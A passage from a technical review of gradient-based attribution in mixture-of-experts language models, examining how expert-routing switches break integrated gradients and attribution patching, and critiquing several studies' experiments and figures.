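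Natural routing is used to explain why the model's output on this input differs from its output on the baseline, while fixed routing is used to explain how the output would have changed if the finally selected experts had been running all along. Fixed routing suits someone who wants to know which words those experts used, but not someone who wants to know why the model answered two prompts differently, since the difference may lie mainly in which experts ran. A residual of zero under fixed routing only confirms that the attributions account for the change in the fixed-routing function, which differs from the model's own, so it isn't a reason to prefer fixed routing.

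The two questions are also easy to mix up. If someone computes gradients under fixed routing but takes the baseline output from the ordinary model, they will compare an attribution of 1 with a change of 4, which again leaves a residual of 3.

### Nguyen's experiment

Nguyen measured how much this matters in a real model. The experiment is part of a larger argument that an attribution score means little until the analyst specifies the question, including what to hold fixed, such as routing.

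OLMoE-1B-7B answered 60 questions from Natural Questions Open, a public set of factual questions, in up to 16 tokens each. For each answer token, Nguyen applied integrated gradients to that token's logit, starting from a baseline of all-zero embeddings. This was done with natural routing, where the router selected experts again at each step along the path, and with fixed routing, where the code replayed the selections from the real input but let the gate weights vary.

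To get one number per question, Nguyen added up the sizes of the residuals over the answer's tokens and divided by the sum of the sizes of the output changes. The figure can exceed 100% when a coarse sum overshoots.

Under natural routing, the median residual across the 60 questions was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Under fixed routing, the median fell smoothly from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. The residual was lower under fixed routing on all the questions with 50 steps and on 57 with 200.

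This is good evidence that recomputing the selections makes completeness worse, but weaker evidence about how much of the output change the jumps account for. According to the decomposition, the residual under natural routing should settle at the size of the net jump as the steps increase, but these medians don't. A good part of the 56%, 121% and 47% must therefore be numerical error. One likely reason is that the switches cut the path into many short pieces with different slopes, and a coarse sum can skip some of them.

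Subtracting 17% from 47% doesn't isolate the jumps either, because the two settings integrate different functions. Measuring the jumps directly would require finding the switches and running the model on both sides of each, which Nguyen doesn't do.

Nguyen also ran pilots on Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, but gives no numbers for them. The residual under natural routing was again large and erratic. Fixing the selections changed it substantially but did not reduce it to a clean, low level. Nguyen also mentions "other mixture-of-experts architectures" on which the residual was stable under natural routing and near zero under fixed routing. The decomposition predicts this pattern, and it would be the best evidence in the paper if Nguyen had named the models and reported the results.

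To rule out a bug, Nguyen applied the same code to a linear model, where it satisfied completeness to within one part in 100,000. The check is useful but easy to pass, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere and even a single step gives the exact answer. A linear model also has no router, so the check can't show whether the code replays selections correctly or whether 200 steps are enough.

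### The remaining 17%

Fixed routing removes the jumps caused by expert switches, and the rest of the computation has no obvious source of jumps, so the residual should go to zero with enough steps and exact arithmetic. Something other than expert switches must explain the 17% left at 200 steps.

The simplest explanation for the residual is that too few steps were used, since it was still falling. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was so nonlinear. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested 100 to 1,500 steps on newer language models. Attributions stabilised at about 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, and the paper used 1,000 for a Qwen model.

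Nguyen's other model, Steerling-8B, also needed many steps. It is a masked-diffusion model, which writes text by filling in blanks in stages instead of going from left to right. It chooses the order as it generates the text, and the attribution code replays that order. The residual of its instruction-tuned version fell from 27% at 128 steps to 13% at 2,048, with a small rise along the way. Steerling differs from OLMoE in too many respects to reveal much about routing, but its results show that a residual can stay above 10% even at 2,048 steps without any expert switches.

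The all-zero baseline probably makes the problem worse. Transformers repeatedly normalise the residual stream, rescaling it to a standard size. Doubling the input to a normalisation step therefore hardly changes its output, unless the input is so close to zero that the small constant added to avoid division by zero dominates. On a path that starts from zero, nearly all the change in the normalised output happens in that tiny region. *LibraGrad* (2024), a paper on attribution for image models, proves that for one common kind of normalisation, integrated gradients computed with a fixed number of steps tends to zero as the constant shrinks.

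A simplified version shows how slow the convergence can be. Let the output be

$$h(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + c^2}}, \qquad c = 0.001$$

This climbs from 0 to 0.995 within the first hundredth of the path and is almost flat afterwards. With evenly spaced steps, integrated gradients recovers about 5% of the total change at 200 steps, 75% at 2,000 and 97.5% at 20,000. Enough steps will capture this rise because it is continuous, but no number of steps would capture a jump.

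*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports a related problem in language models. Gradients near the zero baseline are large and dominate the integral, even though near-zero embeddings are unlike any input the model was trained on. In the paper's example, integrated gradients gave too much weight to early tokens and obscured the word that determined the answer. The paper concludes that integrated gradients work poorly for language models in general, so some of the problems in Nguyen's results may be unrelated to experts.

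Arithmetic precision may matter too. Nguyen ran OLMoE in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

The last candidate is the baseline output. Nguyen doesn't say whether the code recomputed it under fixed routing, and in the one-dimensional example that choice determines whether the residual is 0 or 3. It may not matter for OLMoE, which appears to have no additive bias terms. In a model without them, all-zero embeddings stay zero through every layer because each expert returns zero when its input is zero, so every logit is zero at the baseline, whichever experts run.

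Even when fixed and natural routing give the same outputs at both ends of the path, fixed routing hides the effect of switching experts. Suppose the output is $x$ below 0.6 and $4x$ above it, and the path runs from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$. Both kinds of routing then start at 0 and end at 4. Under natural routing, integrated gradients gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 and misses the jump of 1.8 at the switch. Fixed routing uses the second expert along the whole path, so the slope is 4 throughout and the attribution is 4, which is the correct total. But this counts the 1.8 that came from changing experts as part of the second expert's ordinary response to $x$.

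### Rankings can be useful when the sums are wrong

Nguyen also presents counterevidence. People often use attribution only to rank the tokens in a prompt, and a ranking can be right even if the attribution scores don't add up. Nguyen tested the rankings on OLMoE against five random orderings, over 12 positions. A deletion test removes the highest-ranked tokens first and tracks how fast the score falls, while an insertion test reveals them first and tracks how fast the score recovers.

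The rankings beat random ones on 91% of targets under deletion and 78% under insertion. The completeness residual only weakly predicted a ranking's advantage over random, with rank correlations of −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion. Rankings with larger residuals tended to do slightly worse.

An example with two inputs shows why the connection can be so weak. Let the output be $a + 0.5b$, plus 3 once a switch has happened, and let both inputs go from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients scores $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 0.5, which leaves 3 unexplained. These scores are the same whether $a$ or $b$ causes the switch.

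| | Integrated gradients | Fall in output if removed, when $a$ causes the switch | Fall in output if removed, when $b$ causes the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| $b$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The ranking is right when $a$ causes the switch, although the scores badly understate the importance of $a$, but it is wrong when $b$ causes the switch. The residual is 3 in both cases. Fixed routing reduces the residual to zero but gives the same scores of 1 and 0.5, so the ranking is still wrong when $b$ causes the switch.

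Nguyen's results therefore justify using integrated gradients on this model as a rough guide to which tokens matter. They don't justify concluding that a token with twice the score had twice the effect. Nguyen's claim that the deletion and insertion tests show the rankings "to be correct" is also too strong, because a random ordering is easy to beat. The chat-format markers around the user's question received 36% of the total attribution, much of it on the marker that opens the text. Removing that marker may disrupt the model whatever the question is, so a ranking could do well just by placing it near the top.

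A 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues shows that attribution methods that are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing on certain tasks. Nguyen concludes that the theorem doesn't cover integrated gradients under natural routing, because the method isn't complete there. This removes one proof that the method can fail, but it isn't evidence that the method works. Under fixed routing, the theorem would apply again.

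The tests also score input tokens, not experts or selections. Nguyen doesn't separate the tokens whose removal changes the route from those whose removal doesn't. If most tokens matter mainly as input to the experts that run, a ranking could beat random on 91% of targets and still regularly miss the tokens that determined which experts ran.

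## Predicting what happens when one expert is replaced

A direct way to find out what an expert did is to replace it with one the router didn't select and measure how much the logit difference changes. This change includes the effects of any expert switches that the replacement causes in later layers.

In the four-expert layer from the first section, for example, the router scores were 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0, so experts 1 and 2 ran. At full weight, experts 1, 2 and 3 would move the logit difference by +1, +2 and −3. Replacing an expert in an earlier layer could directly add 0.5 to the logit difference and also raise expert 3's score in this layer from 0.9 to 1.1. Expert 3 would then run instead of expert 2, and this layer's contribution would fall from 1.27 to −0.16. Overall, the replacement would lower the logit difference by 0.93, even though its direct effect was to raise it.

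### Attribution patching and its second-order correction

Attribution patching multiplies the change $\delta = h' - h$ by the gradient. In this example it predicts +0.5, because the gradient holds the later expert selection fixed.

Researchers already knew from dense models that attribution patching can miss large effects. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, traced many of the misses to attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. A softmax decides how much each token reads from the others. When one of its weights is close to 1, the slope is nearly zero, even if a large change would bring the weight down to 0. They therefore recomputed the attention weights exactly and used gradients only for the rest of the model. They also found that a component's direct effect can nearly cancel its effect through later layers, so that a small error in either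 makes the estimate far too small. To reduce this cancellation, they computed the gradient repeatedly, blocking a different layer each time, and averaged the sizes of the estimates.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use a more general correction, which adds the next term of the Taylor series:

$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = \delta\cdot\nabla f(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

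The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$, which describes how the slopes change. The full matrix would be enormous, but the formula needs only its product with $\delta$. Backpropagation first gives the gradient, whose dot product with $\delta$ is a single number. Backpropagating again from that number gives $H\delta$. In Zhang and Wang's timings, this took about 2.8 times as long as ordinary attribution patching.

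The correction has to use the curvature of the whole network after $h$. Using only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function raised the error above 750%, which is worse than making no correction.

If $\delta$ is large, a single correction can overshoot. The multi-step version divides the replacement into $K$ equal steps and measures slope and curvature at the start of each one:

$$\hat{\Delta}_K = \sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\left[\frac{1}{K}\,\delta\cdot\nabla f(h_j) + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(h_j)\,\delta\right], \qquad h_j = h + \tfrac{j}{K}\,\delta$$

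Its error is at most $L\,\lVert\delta\rVert^3/(6K^2)$, where $L$ bounds how fast the Hessian changes along the path and $K$ is the number of steps. Doubling $K$ therefore cuts this bound to a quarter.

Zhang and Wang tested the method on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They measured the error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". On Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell from 19.8% with ordinary attribution patching to 8.4% with one step and 3.5% with five. On Pythia-410M, a much smaller model, one step overshot and raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps lowered it to 18.0%.

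The results were much worse when the task was to complete a factual statement. With five steps, the errors were still 32% to 64%, depending on the model, and on most models five steps were only slightly better than one. None of these models has a router, so a large error that remains after extra steps is not enough to show that expert switches are responsible.

The error limit also requires $f$ to be twice continuously differentiable along the path from $h$ to $h'$. Zhang and Wang check this for the usual parts of a dense transformer, but a top-k router breaks the condition wherever the path crosses a tie. In the four-expert example, the one-step estimate is still +0.5 because the output's first and second derivatives with respect to expert 3's score are zero while expert 3 is unselected. As the number of steps increases, the estimate settles at +0.42, while the actual effect is −0.93. The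 estimate falls from +0.5 because raising expert 3's score lowers the output once expert 3 is running, and the gradients then include this effect.

Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the first-order estimate to flag estimates that need correcting. This ratio is zero in the example, so it would not flag an estimate with the wrong sign.

### Replacing experts in Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4

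Xu and colleagues tested how inaccurate these estimates are. They gave Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 the same 158 multiple-choice questions from three difficult collections: 56 from MMLU-Pro, 52 from SuperGPQA and 50 from Humanity's Last Exam. They chose the questions without regard to whether the models could answer them. They used the logit difference between the reference answer and the highest-scoring alternative in the original run as the output.

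Xu and colleagues replaced experts only at the last token of the prompt, in three layers of each model. These were layers 27, 31 and 35 of Qwen's 40 (counting from 0), and layers 17, 21 and 25 of Gemma's 30. In each layer, they removed the active expert ranked first, fourth or eighth by router score and put in one of the 16 highest-scoring inactive experts, which gives 48 possible replacements per layer. The model then recomputed the gate weights for the new set with its usual formula. Some tests made a single replacement, and others made joint replacements in two or three layers at once.

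Xu and colleagues fixed the expert selection in the three layers, keeping the original experts wherever they made no replacement. All the other layers selected experts normally. A replacement in layer 27 could therefore cause a switch in layer 28 but not in layer 31, so the experiment probably understates how many switches a replacement would cause in an unrestricted model.

To apply the derivative formulas, they needed a continuous path from the original experts to the new ones. They ran both sets at the edited layer and combined their outputs, gradually shifting the blend from the original output to the new one. Routers in later layers selected experts again at each point on this path.

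With one, two or three replacements, the five-step estimate was off by about half the average effect on Qwen's MMLU-Pro questions (an error of 0.063 against an average effect of 0.122). It barely improved on ordinary attribution patching, which was off by 0.068.

### Fixing the later selections

The paper's most informative experiment is a control on 24 of the questions, each with 32 joint replacements. Xu and colleagues ran every replacement twice in the real model. Later layers selected experts normally in one run and kept their original experts in the other. Everything else, including gate weights and attention, could still change in both runs.

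| | Qwen3.6, later selections free | Qwen3.6, later selections fixed | Gemma 4, later selections free | Gemma 4, later selections fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, five-step estimate | 0.0553 | 0.00025 | 0.1215 | 0.0014 |
| Average size of the true effect | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| Error relative to the effect | 53% | 0.26% | 34% | 0.34% |
| True top five that the estimate finds | 63.3% | 100% | 78.3% | 98.3% |

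Fixing the later selections cut the error by a factor of more than 200 on Qwen and almost 90 on Gemma, and the error fell on every question. The replacements still had large effects, so the estimate didn't improve merely because there was less to predict. This is much stronger evidence that changes in the later selections cause the error than a large error alone would be. Both runs include the curvature of attention, normalisation and the experts, and five steps handle it almost perfectly when the later selections can't change.

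Using more steps barely reduced the error under natural routing. On eight joint replacements per question, going from 5 steps to 20 changed the error from 0.05692 to 0.05691 on Qwen and from 0.1152 to 0.1134 on Gemma. The decomposition into slopes and jumps predicts this.

At least one later expert selection also changed in 91.5% of Qwen's joint replacements and 83.5% of Gemma's. On average, the selection changed in 3.2 layers in Qwen and 2.3 in Gemma, out of at most ten that were free to change. These counts don't show how large the effect was, because switching between two experts with similar outputs makes little difference.

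*Variational Routing* (2026) offers some independent support. It reports that expert selections became much less stable once random noise in the token vectors had a standard deviation of 0.5% of their average length. If this noise applies separately to every entry, however, it adds up to about 22% of the length of a vector with 2,000 entries, so the routers may be less fragile than the 0.5% figure suggests.

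### Why 91% is not a share of the effect

With later selections fixed, the average effect of a replacement was 91% as large as under natural routing in Qwen and 93% as large in Gemma. Xu and colleagues warn against concluding that later switches account for only the remaining 9% and 7%, and another of their measurements shows why.

Compared with natural routing, fixing later selections changed the effect of each replacement, up or down, by an average of 0.058 on Qwen, more than half the average effect. On Gemma the average change was 0.123, or 31% of the average effect. The average effects under natural and fixed routing were still close because fixing the selections made some effects larger and others smaller. For example, suppose two replacements have effects of 0.15 and 0.05 under natural routing, and both have an effect of 0.09 under fixed routing. The average falls only from 0.10 to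 0.09, so 90% remains, but the individual effects have changed by 0.06 and 0.04.

These average differences are close to the errors of the five-step estimate under natural routing, 0.055 and 0.122. This suggests that the estimate roughly predicts what a replacement would have done if the later selections had stayed the same, and leaves out most of the change the switches cause.

Some researchers want to measure an expert's effect with routing held fixed. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) measures an expert's contribution by suppressing it without choosing a substitute or rescaling the other weights, and states that the results are conditional on the observed routing. These results can't be used to predict what the model would do if it could reroute.

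### Why the integrated-gradients test kept a 17% residual

In Nguyen's experiment, fixed routing still left a median residual of 17% after 200 steps, whereas here it leaves about 0.3% after five steps. Neither paper explains the difference, so the following explanations are inferences from the two set-ups.

Xu and colleagues probably needed far fewer steps than Nguyen mainly because their path was much shorter and smoother. Nguyen changed the whole input, starting from all-zero embeddings, where normalisation makes the output change very abruptly. Xu and colleagues started from a real run and exchanged one expert's output for another's in up to three layers. The residual stream stayed close to its usual values, and only 12 layers came after the earliest replacement.

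Nguyen added up only slopes, while Xu and colleagues also included a curvature term in their formula. On a smooth path, doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error of a sum of slopes, and with the curvature term it cuts the error to about a quarter. Xu and colleagues don't report a sum of slopes alone with later selections fixed, so their results don't show how much the curvature term contributed.

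Number formats may account for some of the rest. Nguyen used bfloat16 (BF16), which keeps two or three significant digits, while Xu and colleagues' main experiments used FP32, which keeps about seven. The models were different too. Repeating Nguyen's test in FP32, with a nonzero baseline, would show how much of the 17% comes from the set-up.

### Estimating the effect of later switches

The five-step estimate works when later expert selections are held fixed, so Xu and colleagues try to predict the effect of changes in those selections separately. They build a simplified model of how replacing an expert affects later routers, run it once letting selections change and once holding them fixed, and add the difference to a one-step second-order estimate.

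1. Run the original model on the prompt. At each router $s$, record the scores $z_s$ and the outputs of the candidate experts, including those that didn't run. Backpropagation supplies the derivatives that connect each layer's output to later router scores and to the logit difference.
2. Force the chosen replacement. This changes the gate weights at the edited layer, with the removed expert's weight going to zero and the new expert's weight becoming positive.
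3. Use the recorded outputs and derivatives to predict how far each score at the next router will move. Call this predicted change $d_t$ at router $t$.
4. Apply that router's real top-k rule and gate formula to the predicted scores. If an expert overtakes another, it enters the selection here.
5. Carry the resulting change forward to the following router, and continue to the end of the model.
6. Repeat the calculation with later selections held at their original values, while the gate weights still respond.

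The key quantity is the change in gate weights that the derivatives don't already cover:

$$r_s = g_s^{\text{new}}(z_s + d_s) - g_s(z_s) - L_s\,d_s$$

The function $g_s$ turns router scores into gate weights, with zeros for unselected experts, and $g_s^{\text{new}}$ does the same after any forced replacement or switch. $L_s$ is the derivative of $g_s$ in the original run. Subtracting $L_s d_s$ avoids counting small changes in gate weights twice, since the derivatives between layers already include them.

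The calculation then moves through the layers in order:

$$d_t = \sum_{s<t} M_{ts}\,r_s, \qquad S = \sum_s R_s\,r_s$$

$M_{ts}$ holds the amount by which each expert at layer $s$, at full weight, would move each score at router $t$. $R_s$ holds the corresponding amounts for the logit difference. The final prediction is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \hat{\Delta}_2 + S_{\text{natural}} - S_{\text{fixed}}$$

In the four-expert example, expert 3's predicted score rises to 1.1. Reapplying the top-k rule gives expert 1 a weight of 0.71 and expert 3 a weight of 0.29, so $S_{\text{natural}}$ is 0.5 − 1.43 = −0.93. With the later selection fixed, $S_{\text{fixed}}$ is 0.5. Subtracting $S_{\text{fixed}}$ from $S_{\text{natural}}$ gives −1.43, and adding this to the second-order estimate of +0.5 gives the correct answer, −0.93. The direct effect appears in both runs of the simplified model and cancels in the subtraction,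 so it has to come from the second-order estimate.

The method works perfectly here because only the gate is nonlinear. In a real model, expert 3's output was recorded on the original residual stream, but the replacement changes that stream before expert 3 runs. The derivatives between layers also come from the original run. Both approximations get worse as the replacement gets larger. Gemma needs an extra adjustment to the gate formula because it normalises the mixture of expert outputs.

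Kramár and colleagues use the same strategy to correct attribution through attention, recomputing the step where the gradient fails and using gradients for the rest. They had to recompute only one softmax, though, while replacing one expert can affect every router after it.

Xu and colleagues didn't fit anything to the measured effects. During earlier development, they chose to add the whole difference without scaling it, and they kept that choice for all the reported questions.

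### How much the correction helps

The main comparison covers all 158 questions, with nine single and four joint replacements per question. The table gives average effects and errors in logits.

| Model and questions | Average effect | First-order error | Five-step error | Corrected error | Reduction from five-step | Questions improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, MMLU-Pro | 0.122 | 0.068 | 0.063 | 0.025 | 60% | 51 of 56 |
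| Qwen3.6, SuperGPQA | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.050 | 0.019 | 63% | 44 of 52 |
| Qwen3.6, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.077 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 62% | 49 of 50 |
| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | 0.300 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.060 | 47% | 50 of 56 |
| Gemma 4, SuperGPQA | 0.226 | 0.098 | 0.072 | 0.041 | 43% | 45 of 52 |
| Gemma 4, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.276 | 0.103 | 0.065 | 0.051 | 22% | 36 of 50 |

The gain is clear in five of the six rows. In the last row it is 0.0146, with a standard error of 0.0094, so it could be partly due to chance.

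Xu and colleagues also tested the simplified model on its own. With switches allowed, its errors were 0.032 on Qwen's MMLU-Pro questions and 0.087 on Gemma's. With later selections fixed, it did about as well as ordinary attribution patching. Most of the improvement on Qwen therefore comes from reapplying the top-k rule, while the curvature term helps more on Gemma.

On the joint replacements used in the control, the correction reduced the error by 45% on Qwen and 41% on Gemma. Much of the remaining error presumably comes from mispredicting the switches or their effects, but some could come from the one-step estimate. A five-step estimate with later selections fixed would remove almost all of that part, but Xu and colleagues don't report this combination.

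Xu and colleagues then tested whether better estimates would change which replacements a researcher examines. For each of the 24 questions, they ranked the 32 joint replacements by the effect size each method predicted, then counted how many of the true top five were also in that method's top five. Random choice would find 16%. On Qwen, the share found rose from 63.3% with the five-step estimate to 79.2% with the correction, a gain of 15.8 percentage points with a standard error of 6.5. On Gemma, it rose from 78.3% to 83.3%, but this is weak evidence of an improvement because the gain of 5.0 points has a standard error of 4.5.

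Missing a member of the top five matters little if the method picks another replacement with almost the same effect. Xu and colleagues therefore also summed the true effects of each method's five choices and expressed the result as a percentage of the best possible total. The correction raised this percentage from 84.3% to 93.1% on Qwen and from 93.5% to 97.5% on Gemma.

In another comparison, Xu and colleagues measured the effect of each replacement alone and added these effects to predict what pairs and triples would do. This method found 69.2% of the top five on Qwen and 76.7% on Gemma, fewer than the correction found without these measurements. The effects don't add up because two replacements can jointly cause a switch that neither would cause alone. In the four-expert layer, expert 3 needs to gain more than 0.1 to overtake expert 2. A replacement that raises expert 3's score by 0.06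 leaves the selection unchanged, but two such replacements together change it.

### Cost and numerical precision

The correction is currently not useful as a shortcut, because running the replacements directly is much faster. On Qwen, running all 32 joint replacements for a question took 2.3 seconds. The correction took 67 seconds to prepare the simplified model and another 44 to compute the second-order estimates, about 48 times as long in total. On Gemma, it took about 38 times as long.

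Testing more replacements on the same prompt wouldn't make second-order estimates faster than running the replacements. The preparation happens only once, but each estimate takes about 1.4 seconds on Qwen, compared with 0.07 seconds to run the replacement.

The simplified model on its own might eventually save time, since each prediction needs only the stored numbers. If predictions took no time, the time saved would equal the preparation time after about 900 replacements on Qwen and 1,050 on Gemma. There are about 110,000 ways to replace one expert in each of the three layers, so a large search could exceed those numbers. On joint replacements, the simplified model found 71.7% of the top five on Qwen, better than the five-step estimate, but 65.0% on Gemma, which is worse.

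The correction also helps less in BF16 than in FP32. In earlier measurements on the MMLU-Pro questions, it reduced Qwen's error by 6% in BF16, from 0.128 to 0.120, and Gemma's by 14%, from 0.163 to 0.140. The reductions in FP32 were 60% and 47%.

Rounding is a likely cause. Felicio (2026) notes in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that BF16 logits in a range of open models are rounded to values 0.0625 to 0.25 apart. Qwen's average effect on these questions is only 0.12. If Xu and colleagues rounded the final logits in the same way, a single rounding step could be as large as the effect they were trying to predict. Rounding can also reorder nearly equal router scores, causing expert switches that exact arithmetic wouldn't predict. Xu and colleagues don't separate these causes.

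The results also cover only replacements in the later part of the model and at one token. Most of these replacements have effects too small to change an answer unless the two options were already close. The control used 24 of the original 158 questions, so it isn't a replication on new text.

Because individual runs take so little time, it may be better to measure some of the effects and use them to correct the remaining estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) do this for dense models in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They measure the effects of 256 neurons per layer on a prompt, some chosen as a representative sample and the rest because their estimated effects are largest. They then shift the estimate for every unmeasured neuron by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing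 time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates.

The correction doesn't require a smooth function, so it could still work when experts switch, but only if the errors on a prompt are mostly in the same direction. Errors from expert switches may not be, since a switch can raise or lower the logit difference depending on which expert comes in. Zhang and colleagues' version for many prompts has a better chance of working because it learns a separate correction for each component. But it would help only if replacing a given expert tended to trigger similar switches across prompts, and they didn't test any mixture-of-experts models.

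## What attribution explains when the route is taken as given

Researchers have used attribution to study which experts help a model recall facts, how neurons become important during training, and what kinds of text each expert handles. Their results describe the experts that ran but explain much less about why the router selected them. Some of the studies also block or mask parts of the model, but the router can then select other experts, which makes the results harder to interpret.

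### Scores for the experts that ran

The score in Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, doesn't use gradients. Let $u$ be the residual stream just before a layer adds its experts' outputs, and let $p(w \mid u)$ be the probability of the answer token $w$ if the model converted $u$ directly into a prediction, skipping the later layers. Expert $i$'s score is

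$$I_i = \log p(w \mid u + g_i E_i) - \log p(w \mid u)$$

An expert's score is the amount by which its weighted output raises the log-probability of the answer. Because the score is a difference rather than a slope, it can handle large changes. But an expert that didn't run has a gate weight of zero, so its score is exactly zero however close it came to being selected. And because the formula skips the later layers, an output that changes which experts the next layer selects gets the same score as one that doesn't.

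Li and colleagues applied the score to prompts about 12 kinds of relations, such as countries and their capitals. Of the 100 highest-scoring neurons in Qwen1.5-MoE, about 75 belonged to shared experts, even though the router had selected four other experts in each layer.

They also claim that mixture-of-experts models score 37% higher per layer than dense ones. This figure compares Qwen1.5-MoE, which has 24 layers, with a dense Qwen model that has 32, after dividing each model's total score by its number of layers. Mixtral and the dense Mistral-7B both have 32 layers, and their scores per layer are almost identical, at 0.212 and 0.211. Most of the 37% therefore seems to come from dividing by fewer layers.

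Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, extend the score to individual neurons by multiplying each neuron's output by its expert's gate weight. They call this Gated-LPI (LPI stands for "log-probability increase"). They tracked the scores through the training of OLMoE and of OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same developer. Between consecutive checkpoints of OLMoE, the 1% of feed-forward neurons that gained the most importance accounted for 49% of all gains on average, compared with 26% in OLMo. The set of most important neurons also changed less over time in OLMoE.

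Wang and colleagues conclude that OLMoE forms a stable core of neurons early in training. The router could explain part of this stability. A neuron's score can rise because its output becomes more useful, or because the router selects its expert on more test prompts or gives that expert a larger gate weight. A router that settled early would make the list of important neurons more stable even if the experts kept changing. Running each version of the model with an earlier version's expert selections would help separate these causes. The router can't be the whole explanation, though, because OLMoE's attention neurons were also more stable than OLMo's, and attention has no router.

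### Blocking experts when the router can choose others

Li and colleagues also blocked experts and measured how much worse the models became at recalling facts. For each kind of relation, they blocked up to ten of the model's most often selected routed experts. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer is always the model's top prediction, 0.5 if it is always second, and so on. The averages in the last row are calculated from their results.

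| Relation | Qwen1.5-MoE, before and after blocking ten experts | OLMoE, before and after | Mixtral, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 0.71 → 0.40 | 1.00 → 0.76 | 1.00 → 0.93 |
| Languages of countries | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.96 → 0.68 | 0.98 → 0.97 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.66 → 0.61 | 0.68 → 0.51 | 0.82 → 0.78 |

The paper's abstract gives the drop on geographic facts as 43% for Qwen1.5-MoE and 76% for OLMoE. The first figure matches the result for capitals, but the second is wrong because OLMoE's score fell *to* 0.76, a drop of 24%. OLMoE was therefore more robust than Qwen1.5-MoE on capitals, although it lost more on average.

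Li and colleagues attribute Qwen's robustness to its greater depth and its shared experts. Mixtral has no shared experts and was about as robust on average, so shared experts can't be necessary for robustness. The three models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to identify the cause.

A small drop is also hard to interpret. According to the paper, OLMoE's router picks alternatives when its usual experts are blocked, so the drop compares the blocked experts with their substitutes. A small drop could mean that the blocked experts did little, or that the substitutes did the same job. In the four-expert layer used earlier, blocking expert 2 lowers the logit difference by 1.27, although expert 2 contributed only 0.54. Blocking is a reasonable way to measure how robust a model is to losing an expert, but it doesn't measure what that expert contributed.

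Another of their tests suggests that substitutes can be poor. With only its shared experts and the top-ranked routed expert, Qwen1.5-MoE had the correct answer among its top ten predictions 82% of the time, close to the 85% with all four routed experts. When the second-ranked expert replaced the top-ranked one, this fell to 4%. This change is much harsher than replacing a single expert, because it presumably affects every layer at once, and the second-ranked expert may also have run with a smaller gate weight.

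Routing also complicates Wang and colleagues' experiment, which masked the 1% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores. The share of prompts with the correct answer in the top ten fell by 35% in OLMoE and by 96% in OLMo, which they take as evidence that OLMoE's knowledge is more distributed. But OLMoE has about a million feed-forward neurons and uses only an eighth of them on any token. If the mask was the same for every prompt, many of the masked neurons in OLMoE would have been in experts that weren't running anyway, whereas every masked neuron in OLMo would normally have run.

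Wang and colleagues' experiment on attention heads is better evidence, because every head runs on every token. Masking the ten most important heads cut performance by 9% in OLMoE and 50% in OLMo, even though ten heads are 4% of OLMoE's total and 1% of OLMo's. OLMoE's router could still select different experts after the masking, and they don't report whether it did. Rerouting may have helped the model compensate for the masked heads.

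### Descriptions of individual experts

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) describe the roles of whole experts. For each expert, they found the passages where its weighted output was largest and asked a language model to describe the expert's role in one sentence. One OLMoE expert, for example, promotes closing brackets in LaTeX. A second language model then used the description to distinguish passages where the expert was active from passages where other experts in the same layer were active, and it did this well for most experts.

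They then tested whether experts influence the output in the way their descriptions suggest. They picked 30 OLMoE experts at random, ten from each of three layers, and had a language model write 20 test cases for each expert from its description. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", one expert should run on "the" and promote "room". They measured each expert's influence with direct logit attribution, which estimates how much an expert's output adds to a token's score without passing through later layers. In most cases, the expert was the largest contributor in its layer or among the eight largest. 80% of the time, the expert didn't run at all on sentences written for other experts.

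Herbst and colleagues call this causal attribution, but they don't intervene on anything. Ranking in the top eight is also a weak result, and less informative than ranking first. OLMoE runs exactly eight experts per layer and the other 56 contribute zero, so any expert that runs and makes a positive contribution is automatically in the top eight.

The comparison with other experts' sentences mostly tests whether the descriptions predict when the router will select an expert. They do so fairly well, which is a useful finding and close to what Lasy and colleagues look for in *RouterInterp*. But direct logit attribution contributes nothing to that part of the result, since it only scores an expert after the router has selected it.

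Herbst and colleagues also find that a neuron in an expert tends to respond to fewer unrelated concepts than a neuron in a dense model. They measured this only on tokens the router sent to the expert. A neuron that responded to both closing brackets and names of months would look specific if the router never sent its expert any months. The finding is therefore about the expert and the router together, as Herbst and colleagues partly acknowledge when they describe the router as a coarse filter.

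### Attribution graphs and what they freeze

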